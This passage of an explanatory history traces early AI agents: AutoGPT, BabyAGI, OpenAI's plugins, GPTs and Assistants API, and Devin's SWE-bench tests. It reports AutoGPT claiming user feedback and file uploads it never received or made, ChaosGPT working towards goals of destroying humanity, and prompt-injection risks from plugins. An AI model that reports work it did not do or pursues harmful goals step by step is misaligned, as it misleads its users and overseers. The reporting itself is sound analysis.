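Xiao thought this was overkill, even though his own company, Jina AI, worked on search software. A run of 50 steps produces very few memories. An ordinary program can compare the current memory against 10,000 others in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. Dan Chen reached the same view after an afternoon with the code, writing in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an essay for Sequoia, that saving the history to a plain file "works just fine". According to Vibe Agent Making, AutoGPT's developers later agreed and replaced the databases with a single file and a standard mathematical function.

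AutoGPT also had simpler faults. When stevenic worked through the prompt by hand, he found that AutoGPT included each of the model's replies twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history, which wasted scarce tokens.

### BabyAGI's to-do list

BabyAGI started with an objective and a first task, which the user wrote into a settings file. It then repeated a cycle:

1. The program took the first task off the list and sent it to the model with the objective and the most relevant earlier results.
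2. It stored the model's answer in Pinecone.
3. A second prompt gave the model the objective, that answer and the remaining tasks, and asked for new tasks.
4. A third prompt asked the model to put the whole list in order of priority.

Nakajima called the three prompts the execution, task-creation and prioritisation agents, although all of them went to the same kind of model. He first wrote the prioritisation prompt only to remove duplicates, because the model kept proposing tasks already on the list. Since the model had to read the whole list anyway, he also asked it to reorder the tasks. He said in the interview that repetition was "absolutely not solved".

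BabyAGI's user supplied only an objective, whereas earlier programs of this kind usually needed a person to set out the steps in order. Its cycle had no step for checking whether the objective had been met or for getting approval, so the program kept running, and OpenAI kept charging for it, as long as the model generated another task. Nakajima thought BabyAGI interested people precisely "because it never stopped".

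### The $14.40 task

Xiao estimated what a run of AutoGPT could cost. He assumed that each step filled GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 for the prompt and 1,600 for the reply. OpenAI charged $0.03 for every 1,000 tokens the model read and $0.06 for every 1,000 it wrote, so a step cost $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288. Xiao assumed a small task would take about 50 steps, which came to $14.40.

For a model that costs *r* dollars per million tokens read and *w* dollars per million written, 50 such steps cost 0.32*r* + 0.08*w*. GPT-4's 2023 prices were $30 and $60, which gives $9.60 for reading and $4.80 for writing. At $3 and $15, the run would cost $2.16. Two-thirds of Xiao's bill was for reading, mostly text the model had already seen. The caching that Bolin describes in Codex would have helped AutoGPT less than it helps current agents, because AutoGPT put the retrieved memories, which changed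 from step to step, before the conversation history.

Users' bills were often much smaller. New Atlas' *The insane promise* describes a run that was stopped after 94 requests and had cost about 45 cents. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, reports spending less than 20 cents in a couple of hours. The New Atlas run averaged about half a cent per request, which would have paid for GPT-4 to read only about 160 tokens. AutoGPT's standing instructions were far longer than that, so most of the requests must have gone to cheaper models. Xiao's figure is best read as the price of a run in which GPT-4 handles every request with a full context window. The developers themselves reported spending as much as $20 on a day of development.

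Xiao's second objection, which cheaper models don't remove, was that AutoGPT had no way to save the steps it had found and run them again. A user who paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would pay the full price again for a Thanksgiving recipe, even though the steps were the same with one word changed. A programmer would have kept the first solution as a function and passed it the name of the festival. AutoGPT could write and run Python files, so a user could have asked it for a program to find recipes. But someone who asked for a recipe got only a recipe, and the next run might take quite different steps.

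### How the runs went wrong

The most common complaint was that AutoGPT got stuck. Xiao collected tweets from people who had left it working overnight and found it stuck in a loop. The New Atlas reviewer asked for easy campfire songs with lyrics and chords. The agent chose five, swapped one without mentioning it, and saved them in an odd arrangement of files. Then it started over and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything. ChatGPT, with an add-on for web access, answered the same request almost at once, although none of its links worked. Another of the reviewer's agents, sent to look for technology stories, fell into a loop of Google searches almost immediately.

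Forgetting was worse in BabyAGI. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware asked it for five Windows 11 tutorials. It wrote the first one, then replaced the whole task list and began again with a new first tutorial, sometimes on a subject it had covered two steps earlier. It would probably have continued until his credit ran out. The prioritisation step, BabyAGI's main novelty, allowed it to keep replacing the list without reaching the second item.

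Piltch's most successful AutoGPT run took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. He wanted a three-page website for an invented web design company, Geek-in-Chief Designs, with a privacy policy stating that the company collects no data. AutoGPT produced the three pages, but the policy read "We may collect, store, and use several types of personal information", and the home page described a team of experienced developers who did not exist. AutoGPT's prompt did not allow it to ask questions, and Piltch, who admitted that he had supplied few details, pointed out that a human designer would have asked some.

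AutoGPT also reported things it hadn't done. In another run, it proposed testing a tutorial on a group of users. Piltch approved, and about ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the text "based on the feedback received". On the website job, it reported successfully uploading the files to a server, though it had no login and, as far as he knew, no command for uploading. Will Knight of Wired gave AutoGPT a simpler job, finding a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one.

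Some steps ran correctly but accomplished nothing. In stevenic's trial, the goal was a short story about flowers. The model searched for the meanings of flowers and started a helper agent to suggest plots, but didn't pass on what it had found. After another helper rated the ideas, the main model needlessly wrote a Python program to pick the highest-scoring one. He concluded that the helpers were unnecessary because they made no decision the main model couldn't have made itself. Removing them roughly halved the number of calls.

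### Why the agents got stuck

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", said the trouble was that models don't know their own limits. Unlike people, he wrote, they are unaware that their context window is finite, that they can barely do mental arithmetic, or that an unlucky sample can "go off the rails". AutoGPT's prompt tried to compensate for the finite context window by reminding the model to save important information, and doutv's agent repeated the reminder before saving its list of links.

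Xiao compared AutoGPT to a programmer with a very simple language, made up of its 20 commands. GPT-4 had to break any problem down into those commands. He thought there were too few of them and that GPT-4 was too poor at dividing problems. For instance, it could fail to recognise when a piece was small enough to solve directly, or solve the same piece twice.

Chen, at Sequoia, wrote that agents were like new consultants, very good at describing plausible solutions and very poor at carrying them out. In one of his examples, an agent tried to open a tweet, received the error "403: Unauthorized" and failed to infer that logging in might give it access. Another agent, planning a birthday party, began by trying to open `daughter_preferences.txt`, a file that had never existed. Chen suggested a smaller set of commands, better error handling and a simple check for loops, but he also thought that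 nothing would work well without better models.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. ReAct had already reported a model repeating the same thought and action in runs of at most seven steps, when its earlier attempts were still in the prompt. That points towards Chen's explanation and the second half of Xiao's, that the model recognized an action had failed but couldn't generate a different one. The scaffold made the problem worse, as stevenic's discoveries show, though he had tested his improvements on very few tasks. Developers couldn't easily tell the two causes apart in 2023, because most people who repaired the scaffold were still using GPT-4.

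### Demonstrations, tests and ChaosGPT

People who had only seen AutoGPT's demonstrations formed a very different opinion of it from those who had spent an evening using it. Fortune described BabyAGI as software that turned GPT-4 into "a useful digital assistant" and could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers. Latent Space named autonomous agents the fifth "killer app" of the new AI, after tools for writing, art, assistance and conversation. Lilian Weng (2023), an AI researcher, was more measured in an overview of agents that June, calling AutoGPT and BabyAGI inspiring proofs of concept.

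Most of the demonstrations came from people with no reason to show their failures, and some were selling something. Joshua Browder, the chief executive of DoNotPay, tweeted in late April that he had given AutoGPT access to his bank account and email, and that it had saved him $217.85, partly by cancelling subscriptions. DoNotPay's own app was involved, and the New Atlas reviewer suspected that it had done most of the work. He called the episode fine marketing. He also found that when people tweeted that AutoGPT had made a whole website, the result was often a contact form on a coloured background.

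AutoGPT did sometimes finish a task. In Cosmos' *Tooling up with Auto-GPT*, it produced a list of recent scientific discoveries and then stopped by itself. The writer could have done the same with a web page and ChatGPT, but was impressed that AutoGPT needed only a request. Chen also thought agents were best at this kind of research, which starts with a search and ends with a summary.

Piltch tried both programs for a couple of weeks and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". He still thought the concept was solid and expected rapid progress. New Atlas also had high hopes for the technology but was surprised by how pedestrian its output was. These reviewers tested only a handful of tasks each, so their reviews are weak evidence of how often AutoGPT failed overall. But they chose ordinary jobs and reported what happened, so their reviews are better evidence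 than the tweets.

Nakajima was among the least surprised by the disappointment. He told an interviewer that people were "already disappointed that Baby AGI can't do everything for them", which he had never meant it to do. He expected a short lull in interest before useful tools arrived, and thought specialised agents would come first because they are easier to build.

The AutoGPT run that reached the general press was a joke in poor taste called ChaosGPT. An anonymous user gave the agent five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. It used AutoGPT's standard web search and tweet commands to look for information on nuclear weapons and post hostile tweets about human beings, and Fox News covered it on 10 April. The episode is no evidence that the model wanted any of this, because a person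 had typed in the goals, and it showed no ability beyond searching and posting. It did show that an agent would work towards a plainly harmful goal if the separate steps looked harmless. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, noted with approval that BabyAGI had refused to turn the world into paperclips.

Chen complained that agents had probably done more to spread fear of superintelligence than to bring it closer. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said in Fortune that the most immediate danger was an accidental bill from OpenAI, but that systems able to act across the internet could become hard to control and deserved careful assessment.

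### What became of them

Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in venture funding in October 2023. By July 2024 its developers had largely replaced the program that people had starred, according to Vibe Agent Making. The new AutoGPT had a visual editor in which users connected "blocks", each with a defined input and output, into a sequence. This is close to what Anthropic calls a workflow. It also answers Xiao's second objection, because users can save a sequence and run it again with different inputs.

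AutoGPT had 188,200 GitHub stars in late November 2026, according to Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*, so more than half date from roughly its first month. It had gained only 826 in the previous 61 days, about half as many as on 2 April 2023 alone. Its developers merged 1,412 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in the same period, or about 23 a day, but its public reputation is based on a program it no longer offers.

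Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and reused the name for an experimental framework in which an agent builds its own functions. In the new framework's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in part, he says he learned from earlier attempts to expand BabyAGI that the best way to make a general agent is to start with "the simplest thing that can build itself". He presents the framework as a place to try out ideas and doesn't recommend it for real work.

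The idea of an agent that runs by itself came back in 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on its user's behalf. An interview in The Indie Feed's *The Agent Revolution* (2026) describes a "claw" as a layer on top of ordinary agents that keeps looping without constant supervision and has a more elaborate memory than the summaries most agents rely on. AutoGPT had stood out in 2023 for the same two features, its continuous mode and its long-term memory, but reviewers had found that neither worked well. Since then, models had improved from getting lost on music websites to completing software tasks that take a person hours, which supports Chen's view that AutoGPT had mainly needed a better model.

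Memory also matters more to an agent that runs for weeks than to one that stops after 50 steps, so Xiao's case against AutoGPT's database doesn't apply to OpenClaw. The risk of leaving an agent unsupervised remains, and it grows with what the agent can do. AutoGPT's developers recommended a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, only for tasks that needed high security. The interview describes a claw as working inside its own sandbox from the start.

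## OpenAI's plugins, GPTs and Assistants API

A week before Richards uploaded AutoGPT, OpenAI announced a more cautious way of letting a model act. AutoGPT let the model work out how to reach a goal, while OpenAI added actions one at a time to ChatGPT, which people already used to get answers. Over the next eight months it introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, then function calling, which let developers build similar connections into their own programs, and finally GPTs and the Assistants API. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests one program accepts from another.) By December 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn plugins and the Assistants API and was about to withdraw GPTs, but it still offered function calling.

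### Plugins

In its launch post of 23 March, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI compared plugins to "eyes and ears" for a language model. Twelve outside organisations built the first ones, including the travel sites Expedia and Kayak, the grocery service Instacart and the workplace chat program Slack.

A developer had to supply an API, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepted, and a short file called a manifest. OpenAI's example manifest, for a to-do list, describes the plugin once for people ("Manages your TODOs!") and once for the model ("An app for managing a user's TODOs"). ChatGPT put each enabled plugin's documentation into the prompt, and the model used it to decide whether to call the service and what to request. Developers were therefore writing part of ChatGPT's prompt, and the model might not use a working service if its description was vague.

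Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a conversation. They could choose up to three, according to an installation guide from MIT Sloan, and ChatGPT might still answer without using any. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user also made the final decision on purchases. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT found a recipe, put together an Instacart order for the ingredients and sent the user to Instacart's website to check out.

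OpenAI limited its own two plugins in a similar way. The web browser could only send GET requests, which fetch pages, so it couldn't submit forms. The code interpreter ran Python in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could be used for prompt injection and to send fraudulent emails. The next month, Willison described a similar attack on an email assistant.

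Developers were quick to try plugins. On launch day, Willison (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* that the feature could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups". The next day he connected ChatGPT to Datasette, his open-source program for publishing data online, as he describes in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*. Datasette already accepted database queries through an API, and he knew that OpenAI's models could write those queries, so he already had most of what he needed.

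Developers were eager to build plugins, but the plugins didn't get much use. By June, Willison was using OpenAI's browser and code interpreter every day, but he didn't regularly use any outside developer's plugin. He agreed with another developer, Matt Rickard, that "Chat is not the right UX for plugins" (UX means user experience). Rickard argued that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and that people who don't know find it hard to steer the model by chatting. The break-even rule for delegating a task also supports this view. If booking a table takes two minutes by hand, and describing the task and checking the result take a minute each, a plugin saves no time even if it never fails.

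According to Gizmodo, Altman also told the software company Humanloop in an interview that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning there wasn't enough demand for them. OpenAI later asked for the article about the interview to be taken down.

### One function call from start to finish

Function calling let developers use the mechanism behind plugins outside the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on 13 June, announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo trained to detect when a request needed outside software and to reply with a structured call. Before that, AutoGPT had relied on a long prompt to make GPT-4 reply in a fixed format.

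One of OpenAI's examples is the question "What's the weather like in Boston?" The developer sends it to the model with a schema, a formal description of a function in the developer's program:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Look up the weather in a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
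    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The schema tells the model that the function needs a location and can also take a unit, which must be one of two words. The model replies with a tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Boston, MA\"}"
}
```

The arguments arrive as a piece of text, which the developer's code has to convert into data before it can run the function. The code also has to choose a unit, because the model left that out:

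```python
args = json.loads(call["arguments"])
result = get_current_weather(
    args["location"],
    args.get("unit", "fahrenheit"),
)
```

Suppose the weather service returns this:

```json
{"temperature": 72, "unit": "fahrenheit", "conditions": "sunny"}
```

The program adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model again, which can then write that Boston is sunny and 72°F. One question therefore takes two requests to the model and one to the weather service. At first the model could make only one function call per reply, so a message that needed *k* actions took *k* + 1 requests to the model. In November OpenAI let the model make several function calls at once, which cut this to two requests when the actions didn't depend on each other.

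The developer decided whether the user had to confirm a function call before it ran. OpenAI's examples included looking up the weather, which hardly needs approval, and sending an email, where a careful programmer would show the user the draft and wait for a click. OpenAI recommended asking for confirmation before sending emails, posting publicly or making purchases. It also advised developers to take information only from tools they trusted, because of the risk of prompt injection, but the API didn't enforce either precaution.

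It also did not limit how many calls a program could make. Willison (2023), in *Function calling and other API updates*, a short post named after OpenAI's, compared the new feature to the ReAct pattern. A developer who ran the Python above in a loop until the model stopped requesting functions had the core of an agent. OpenAI was therefore much less cautious with developers than with ChatGPT's users. Codex's tool calls still have the same basic form, a named function with its arguments.

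### GPTs and Altman's limit on planning

OpenAI held its first developer conference, DevDay, in San Francisco on 6 November 2023. Altman told the audience that people would eventually just ask a computer for what they needed and it would do the work. He said "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to handle the safety problems of such agents, and presented GPTs as a small first step.

A GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Its builder writes instructions, uploads reference files and chooses tools such as web search. The builder can also add "actions", which connect the GPT to an outside API much as plugins did. The model decides when to use these tools. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the user may have to approve a request before it goes to an outside service, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action.

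Casey Newton, a technology journalist, built a GPT after the conference. In Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, he describes answering a few questions about what he wanted and getting a copy editor within seconds, without writing code. He had been checking his columns with ChatGPT for several weeks, and about seven in ten of the changes it suggested were to things that weren't wrong. He was still grateful for the mistakes it caught, because he could ignore the unnecessary suggestions. At that rate, a program that applied its own corrections would have made about seven needless changes for every three useful ones.

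Newton pointed out that his copy editor wasn't what developers would call an agent, because it took no actions through other services. A demonstration at the conference came closer. An OpenAI employee used a GPT connected to Zapier, a service that links other programs, to search her calendar for clashing appointments and send a Slack message about one of them.

Newton asked Altman which actions OpenAI would let GPT-4 take on the internet. Altman said that, for now, clear and direct actions were fine but anything involving high-level planning was not. This rule limits the length of a task more than its danger, because a single direct action can delete a file or send money, while a long research plan may do no harm. It does reduce compounding errors, because a task like the calendar demonstration has only two steps. It also meant that users had usually asked for each action, which was not true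 of AutoGPT users who approved ten steps in advance.

GPTs did little that developers recognised as the work of an agent. Latent Space, which had called autonomous agents a "killer app" in April, noted that GPTs lacked the open-ended loop that many people considered central to an agent. A GPT responded to a message and then waited for the next one. It could still count as an agent under LangChain's broad definition, but users couldn't give it a goal and leave it working overnight. Six months later, Altman told MIT Technology Review that he wanted a "super-competent colleague" that could go away and work.

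### What the Assistants API took over

The Assistants API let developers build something similar to a GPT into their own products. OpenAI described it in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) as a first step towards "agent-like experiences" in developers' applications, and said it would do much of the "heavy lifting" they had been doing themselves.

The developer created an assistant by supplying instructions, a choice of model and a list of tools. OpenAI stored each conversation on its servers as a "thread". To get a reply, the developer's program added the user's message to the thread, started a "run" and kept checking, once a second in OpenAI's sample code, until the run had finished. During the run, the model chose which tools to use. It could write and run Python repeatedly to work on a hard problem, or search uploaded documents. If the model called one of the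 developer's own functions, the run paused until the program returned a result. Developers could ask the user for approval during the pause, but OpenAI's built-in tools ran without pausing.

This saved developers much of the work of setting up infrastructure. AutoGPT's developers had set up databases to give their agent a memory, and the retrieval plugin that OpenAI released in March had required developers to choose among six databases and host the software themselves. With the Assistants API, they could upload a file and let OpenAI split it into pieces, compute the embeddings and choose a search method. Some developers also liked managing their assistants from OpenAI's dashboard. One who worked for a law office said it let him show the people who paid him what the assistants did without showing them Python code.

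But developers gave up control over the parts they no longer had to build. OpenAI advertised threads as "infinitely long", but a model can read only what fits in its context window, so OpenAI's software had to decide which messages the model would see. That choice affected the quality of the answers and the bill. GPT-4 Turbo, released the same day, had a context window of 128,000 tokens and cost $0.01 for every 1,000 tokens it read, so a full window cost $1.28 each time the model read it. Its lower prices compared with GPT-4 helped developers who kept their prompts short. Xiao's AutoGPT run, which he had estimated at $14.40 with GPT-4, would have cost $5.60 with the new model.

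Built-in document search also threatened some companies that built on OpenAI's API. A start-up that sold software for asking questions about a customer's files now had to compete with a feature that any developer could switch on. The same feature made it cheaper to start a company that needed document search as part of a larger product, so both halves of Willison's remark about start-ups applied.

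### Plugins close and the GPT Store opens

On the day of the conference, OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen. Developers who had built them were angry when they learned by email that OpenAI was phasing plugins out in favour of GPTs. Logan Kilpatrick, who ran OpenAI's developer relations, replied to one developer that plugins weren't "going away yet" and that he expected most people to move once the GPT Store, a public directory of GPTs, opened.

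OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024 and ended plugins that April, just over a year after introducing them. Users could not start a new conversation with a plugin after 19 March or continue an old one after 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

OpenAI explained the closure by saying that many users and builders had adopted GPTs. It said the plugin store had a little over 1,000 plugins, while the GPT Store already had hundreds of thousands of GPTs. But making a plugin required building or already running an API, while Newton made his GPT in seconds by chatting. As with AutoGPT's GitHub stars, the high count is weak evidence that people found GPTs useful.

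### The end of the Assistants API

The Assistants API never left its beta, or trial, stage. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a replacement, the Responses API, and said it planned to retire the older one in the first half of 2026, according to a statement quoted by a user in *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, a thread on the company's forum. That August it set the shutdown date for a year later. OpenAI's *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) describes Assistants as the company's "early take" on how to build agents, from before it had reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

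Some developers welcomed the change, and one was glad to stop keeping his own conversation records. Another had built a product on Assistants after OpenAI promoted it, and asked how anyone could trust that the new API wouldn't be retired too. A third replied that replacing parts was normal in software and that the warning had been clear for months. Developers also had practical objections. Saved "prompts" replaced assistants, but developers could create them only by hand in OpenAI's dashboard, and one developer had a program that created assistants automatically.

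OpenAI shut the Assistants API down on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* supports developers' earlier concerns about lock-in. The request for retrieving old messages no longer works, and OpenAI tells developers to use the copies their own applications stored. Developers who left the only copy with OpenAI and didn't export it in time have lost access to those conversations. OpenAI is now retiring saved prompts as well.

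Developers who follow the guide also take back some of the work, because their own code now has to trim the conversation history, retry failed requests and run the tool loop. With OpenAI's built-in tools, however, the model can take several steps in response to a single request. The Assistants API had supplied a loop in 2023, when models often needed help to get through one. By 2026 the models could manage more of the work themselves, and a product that supplied the loop had less to offer.

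### ChatGPT after chat

GPTs outlasted plugins and the Assistants API. Personal accounts could no longer create them by 18 August 2026, when a user copied the new rule into *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. Affected business customers lost the ability on 26 October. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for existing GPTs, but some workspaces, including those that meet the US government security standard FedRAMP, have until 11 February 2027.

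OpenAI's replacement for GPTs is called plugins. *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026) traces the name from plugins to GPTs to "apps" and back to plugins in July 2026. The new plugins combine written instructions, reference files and connections to other programs. According to the software company Alpic, those connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In its original plugin announcement, OpenAI predicted that open standards for connecting applications to AI would emerge, and hoped its own design would be an early attempt at one.

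Builders have had difficulty moving their GPTs. A thread on OpenAI's community forum about losing access to GPTs had 112 replies by 18 November, up from 44 a month earlier, and one builder titled a complaint "One Month of Work Leading to a Dead End!" People whose GPTs moved without trouble had little reason to post, so the threads are better evidence of what went wrong than of how often.

The change of name was part of a larger plan. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was preparing to rebuild ChatGPT as a "superapp" before going public, in a story that included the remark "chat is dead". According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper relied on unnamed current and former employees and described a belief within the company that the future belonged to agents that could carry out complex tasks such as booking travel. OpenAI had promised something similar in March 2023, when Expedia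 and Kayak built two of the first plugins. Before the superapp plan, OpenAI had also released Operator and ChatGPT agent, which used websites on a person's behalf.

At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities" (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). An agent with a continuing job has to decide for itself what to do next, which is the kind of planning Altman had ruled out at the first conference. Over nearly three years of gradual deployment, OpenAI had moved that limit a long way. It still kept conversation, describing ChatGPT as a place where people and agents would work together, and counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its products.

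## Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

On 12 March 2024, a start-up called Cognition introduced Devin, an agent for the kind of work Altman had ruled out for GPTs. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Scott Wu, the company's chief executive, had won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

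This was a bold promise. If any wrong decision ruins the task, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions per task must be right 99.93% of the time to finish half its tasks. Wu also wrote that Devin could fix its mistakes, so its success depended heavily on how often it noticed them.

### A launch by video

Devin had its own sandboxed computer in the cloud, with a shell (a program for typing commands), a code editor and a web browser. With these it could in principle do most of what a programmer does at a keyboard, whereas AutoGPT had chosen from a list of 20 commands. Users typed a request into a chat, watched Devin work and could correct it along the way.

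Cognition demonstrated Devin in short videos. In one, Devin read a blog post and ran an image generator to make pictures with hidden messages. In another, it built a website for the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and added features as the user requested them. It also fixed bugs in an open-source book and set up the training of a language model from a link to research code. Cognition said it had also given Devin real jobs on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers, "and it could do those too!"

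Few people could check these claims, because Cognition had given early access to a small group and invited everyone else to join a waiting list, under the heading "Hire Devin". It also announced that it had raised $21 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

A year later, *Anatomy of a Viral Product Video* (sallysliu, 2025) examined the endorsements that Cognition had reposted on launch day. They came from 15 people with about three million followers in total. Only five of these people showed signs of having tested Devin, and none of the 15 seemed to be an ordinary customer. The main video had more than 1.1 million views by then. Within a month of the launch, Cognition's valuation had risen from $350 million to $2 billion.

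Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had tried Devin. He wrote that the examples weren't just cherry-picked and that Devin was "very impressive in practice", according to LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024). But Wu's launch post had thanked Collison and his brother for their support, so he was hardly neutral. Alex Atallah, a former chief technical officer of the online marketplace OpenSea, said Devin was the first agent he had used that felt like a real, useful person.

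Most other developers had to judge from the videos. Pietro Schirano, a developer at EverArt, told LeadDev that the demonstration was really good but that GPT-4 could do a lot of it if simply asked. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University who said he had not used Devin, expected it to make systematic errors. He doubted that an engineer could always repair the project afterwards, a problem that success rates don't measure.

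The most thorough early criticism came from Gergely Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, he wrote that Devin had solved about one in seven of the GitHub issues it attempted, by Cognition's own figures, and that a junior engineer should do at least as well. He had also expected to find that Devin had built part of Cognition's website, but found no sign of this.

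Orosz thought Cognition chose the grand title because of the market. More than 1.3 million developers were already paying for GitHub Copilot and had little reason to switch to a start-up's assistant, so promising to replace the programmer was one of the few ways left to get noticed. He recalled that in 1959 the designers of COBOL, a programming language for business, had wanted people without technical training to write programs, but the language had instead created demand for COBOL programmers. The crowded market gave Cognition a reason to exaggerate, but whether it did depended on how Devin worked.

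### Seventy-nine issues out of 570

The best evidence in Devin's favour was its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark that a Princeton-led team had released the previous autumn. Its 2,294 problems come from popular open-source Python projects. Each pairs an issue, a bug report or request filed on GitHub, with the pull request that resolved it. The pull request must include a test that failed before the change and passed after it. The system receives the issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, and gets credit only if its own change passes every test. Unlike HumanEval, SWE-bench requires the system to find where to make the change in an existing project.

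Three days after the launch, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) described how the company ran the test. To save time, Cognition used a random sample of 570 issues, a quarter of the total. Its engineers set up the software each project needed, then gave Devin the issue with a standard instruction, a limit of 45 minutes and no further help. They removed the link to GitHub and all later versions of the code so that Devin couldn't download the real fix, and they checked the successful runs to make sure it hadn't found the fix elsewhere. After each run they restored the original test files so that Devin couldn't pass by weakening a test.

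Devin solved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%. The best earlier results came from Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023.

| System | What it received | Could it run code? | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, "unassisted" | The issue and files chosen by a keyword search | No | 1.96% |
| Claude 2, "assisted" | The issue and the exact files to edit | No | 4.80% |
| Devin | The issue and the whole project | Yes | 13.86% |
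| Devin, given the tests | The issue, the whole project and the final tests | Yes | 23% (of 100) |

Neither of Claude 2's scores is strictly comparable with Devin's, as Cognition acknowledged. Devin had to find the right files by itself, which was harder than Claude 2's task in the assisted setting. But Devin could also open more files, run the program, read the errors and try again, while Claude 2 had to write its answer in one go. Cognition's technical report compares Devin with Claude 2's higher score, which makes Devin's score about three times the previous best, while the launch post led with the lower one, which makes it seven times.

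Devin's score is also less exact than its two decimal places suggest, because it comes from only 570 issues. Sampling error alone means its score on the full benchmark could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 17%. Even 11% is more than twice the assisted score, so the improvement was real.

One of the solved issues shows how the loop helped. Someone had reported a problem in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and suggested a line of code to fix it. Devin copied the line to the place the report specified, but the line used a variable that had not been defined yet. Devin then added the report's example to the tests, ran them and got an error. It corrected its change, and the tests passed. Claude 2 could have made the same mistake but would not have received the error message.

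Devin failed to fix an issue in SymPy, an algebra program, about comparing rounded numbers. The fix required changing four comparisons in the code for rounding down and rounding up. Devin instead changed one comparison in the code for a different function. It came much closer on another scikit-learn issue, which required adding an option to all of the library's dataset loaders. Devin added it to several but missed two, and SWE-bench gives no credit for a partial fix. A programmer reviewing that change might have finished it in a few minutes, so in such cases the benchmark understates how useful an agent is.

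Cognition noted that 72% of Devin's successful runs lasted more than ten minutes, and took this as a sign that the ability to iterate helped. That may well be right, but the company didn't give the same figure for the failed runs, and an agent that is stuck also takes a long time.

In a further experiment, Cognition gave Devin the final tests along with each issue, and it solved 23 of 100. With so small a sample, the true improvement could have been anything from almost nothing to about 18 percentage points. The experiment resembles a real way of working with an agent, since programmers often write the test before the code. It also exposed a fault in SWE-bench. One test, from the web framework Django, checks for an exact error message that nobody could work out from the issue, so, as Cognition pointed out, a system that can't see the tests can't get a perfect score.

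By September 2026 Devin scored 90 on SWE-bench, according to DoNews' *三个华裔95后，让人类程序员无路可退？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site. The column doesn't give a source or specify the version of the benchmark. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 issues from the benchmark that human reviewers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests, and AI companies have often quoted scores on it since. If Devin's 90 is from that set, it isn't directly comparable with the 13.86% of 2024. The issues and their solutions have also been public for years. Cognition conceded in 2024 that the models behind Devin and the models it compared Devin with had seen data from the same projects, and later models have had more chances to see it. METR's time horizons are better evidence that coding agents have improved a great deal since Devin's launch.

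### The open-source versions

Cognition kept Devin's code private, so other developers began building their own versions. Volunteers started OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands, within days of the launch. In early April the Princeton researchers behind SWE-bench released SWE-agent, which gave GPT-4 a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files. SWE-agent solved about 12% of the full benchmark, within the margin of error of Devin's score.

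Devin also relied at first on OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and then GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here*. Wu credited Devin's abilities to Cognition's "advances in long-term reasoning and planning". But within about three weeks, a university group came very close to Devin's score using a model that anyone could pay to use. Most of Devin's lead over Claude 2 therefore probably came from letting a model look around a project and run its code. Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other coding agents that summer, when simple loops matched elaborate ones.

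Open-source agents were also easier to trust. During the arguments about Devin that April, one developer recommended SWE-agent, saying that nobody can fake an open-source program.

### The Upwork job

Those arguments were mainly about the Upwork video. In April 2024, Carl, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video examining it closely. He used AI coding tools himself and said he objected to hype. He singled out Cognition's text under the Upwork video, which invited people to watch Devin get paid for doing work.

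His main points were these:

- **The request.** The client had not asked for any code. They wanted instructions for running an existing computer-vision program on EC2, Amazon's rented servers. Cognition gave Devin a different request, and Devin never produced those instructions.
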